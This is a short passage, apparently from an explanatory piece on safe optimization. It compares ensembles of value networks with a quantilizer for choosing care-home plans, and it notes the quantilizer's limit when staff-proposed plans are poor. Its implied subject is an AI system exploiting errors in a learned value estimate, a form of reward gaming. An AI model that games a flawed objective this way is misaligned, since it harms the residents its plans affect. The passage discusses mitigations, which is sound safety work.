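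Combining the remedies works better than using only one. With five networks and a quantilizer, the program does better than when it uses a single network to choose the best of 1,000 plans, even when the errors are pure noise. But the quantilizer can only choose from plans the staff might have come up with. In a badly run home, few of those plans may be good, so the program would give up the most value where residents most need a change.
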